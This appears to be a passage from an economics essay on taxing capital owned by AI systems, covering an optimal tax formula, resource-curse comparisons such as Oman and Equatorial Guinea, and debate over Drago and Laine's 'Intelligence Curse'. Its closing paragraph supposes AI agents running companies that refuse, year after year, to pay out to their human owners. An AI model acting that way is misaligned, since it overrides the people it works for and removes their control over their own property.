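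In the simplest version, where doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more unit (an η of 1), the best tax rate is

tax rate = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's enjoyment relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% a year. The rate doesn't depend on how fast the capital grows. Faster growth rewards waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they need the money less, and the two effects cancel out.

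The table shows the result if the entity starts with 100 machines and has 120 at the end of each year, after spending on its own goals but before tax.

| Tax rate | People receive in year 1 | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 81 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25 | 49 |
| 16.7% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 36 | 6 | 1 |

A 4% tax takes 4.8 of the 20 machines gained that year, or nearly a quarter. With an η of 2, which makes people less willing to wait, Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11%.

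The formula doesn't account for the minimum people need to survive. If they needed 10 units to live, they would starve in the first year under a 4% tax. The government would have to take about 8% at first, and could lower the rate to 4% only once the capital had roughly doubled.

Governments already tax companies, so they could collect this tax without recognising AI systems as persons. But today's company taxes largely spare profits reinvested in machines, which this tax would have to reach. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, so one that spent all its profit on machines might owe almost nothing.

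The greater difficulty is that the entity in the model pays whatever the government demands and can't move abroad, hide its assets or influence an election. A country that taxed its AI capital at 4% a year would also fall behind one that didn't. If both started with the same amount, the country with the tax would have 44% as much capital as the other after 20 years. Governments that feared a rival's army would be reluctant to accept that gap without an agreement.

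### Whether states would still look after people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments might not want to act. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think a state funded by taxes on AI companies instead of on wages would have less reason to look after its people. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue. They expect production to follow the goals of the powerful, such as territory or a colony on Mars, and think much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers.

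The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

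Household consumption in Equatorial Guinea was very low for such a rich country. In a 2006 survey, about 77% of people consumed less than the national poverty line, although output per person was over $10,000. In Norway, household consumption fell from about 45% of output in 2019 to about a third in 2022, when gas prices soared, yet Norwegians were consuming more than before. The low share was a poor measure of how well off Norwegians were, because the state was saving much of the gas money in a publicly owned fund.

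Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Princeton's Andlinger Center describes a model in which regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are more likely to avoid the resource curse.

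The comparison can't prove that institutions made the difference. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway differs in too many other ways from Congo, another of its examples. Some political scientists doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic.

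Oman is hard for both sides to explain, because its rulers looked after people without needing their taxes or votes. Eibl and Hertog argue that the rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with automated surveillance and armed drones. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so their experience may understate the danger from advanced AI.

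### Power that people hold beforehand

The best reply to Drago and Laine is that people will still have votes and property when automation begins, and can use them before their labour loses its value. Democracies already spend heavily on people who don't work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support the retired, account for about a third of American federal spending. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits.

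This evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw pensions themselves, and they can go on strike if a government ignores them. Existing owners are less reliable allies. They want courts to enforce their claims, but the richest, who own most of the shares, would also pay most of the new taxes.

Timing may therefore matter more than the choice of remedy. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have created new kinds of tax after earlier economic upheavals, though sometimes late. A twenty-year delay did limited harm when the economy grew by 2% a year and still needed workers. At 20% a year, the economy would grow nearly fortyfold in that time, and its owners might by then be able to block the tax. Buying shares early for a public fund avoids some of this risk, and if AI disappoints,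 the public still owns the shares.

### What would settle it

Government budgets will provide the first evidence. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine's argument implies that if that share rises as wages shrink, spending on health, schools and income support will fall relative to what governments could afford. If democracies keep up this spending while autocracies cut it, votes are protecting it as workers' bargaining power used to, but if both cut it, votes aren't enough to protect it.

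Ownership is harder to check. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes an index of the share of all income that goes to labour and capital belonging to AI systems. Under current law the index would be zero, and it could remain zero even if people had lost control of every company they owned. Regulators would learn more by tracing who ultimately owns the largest automated companies and recording what happens when those owners ask for their money. People would still be in control if companies paid out when a majority of their human owners voted for it, even against the advice of the software in charge, but not if managers, trusts or AI agents could refuse year after year and courts upheld the refusals.
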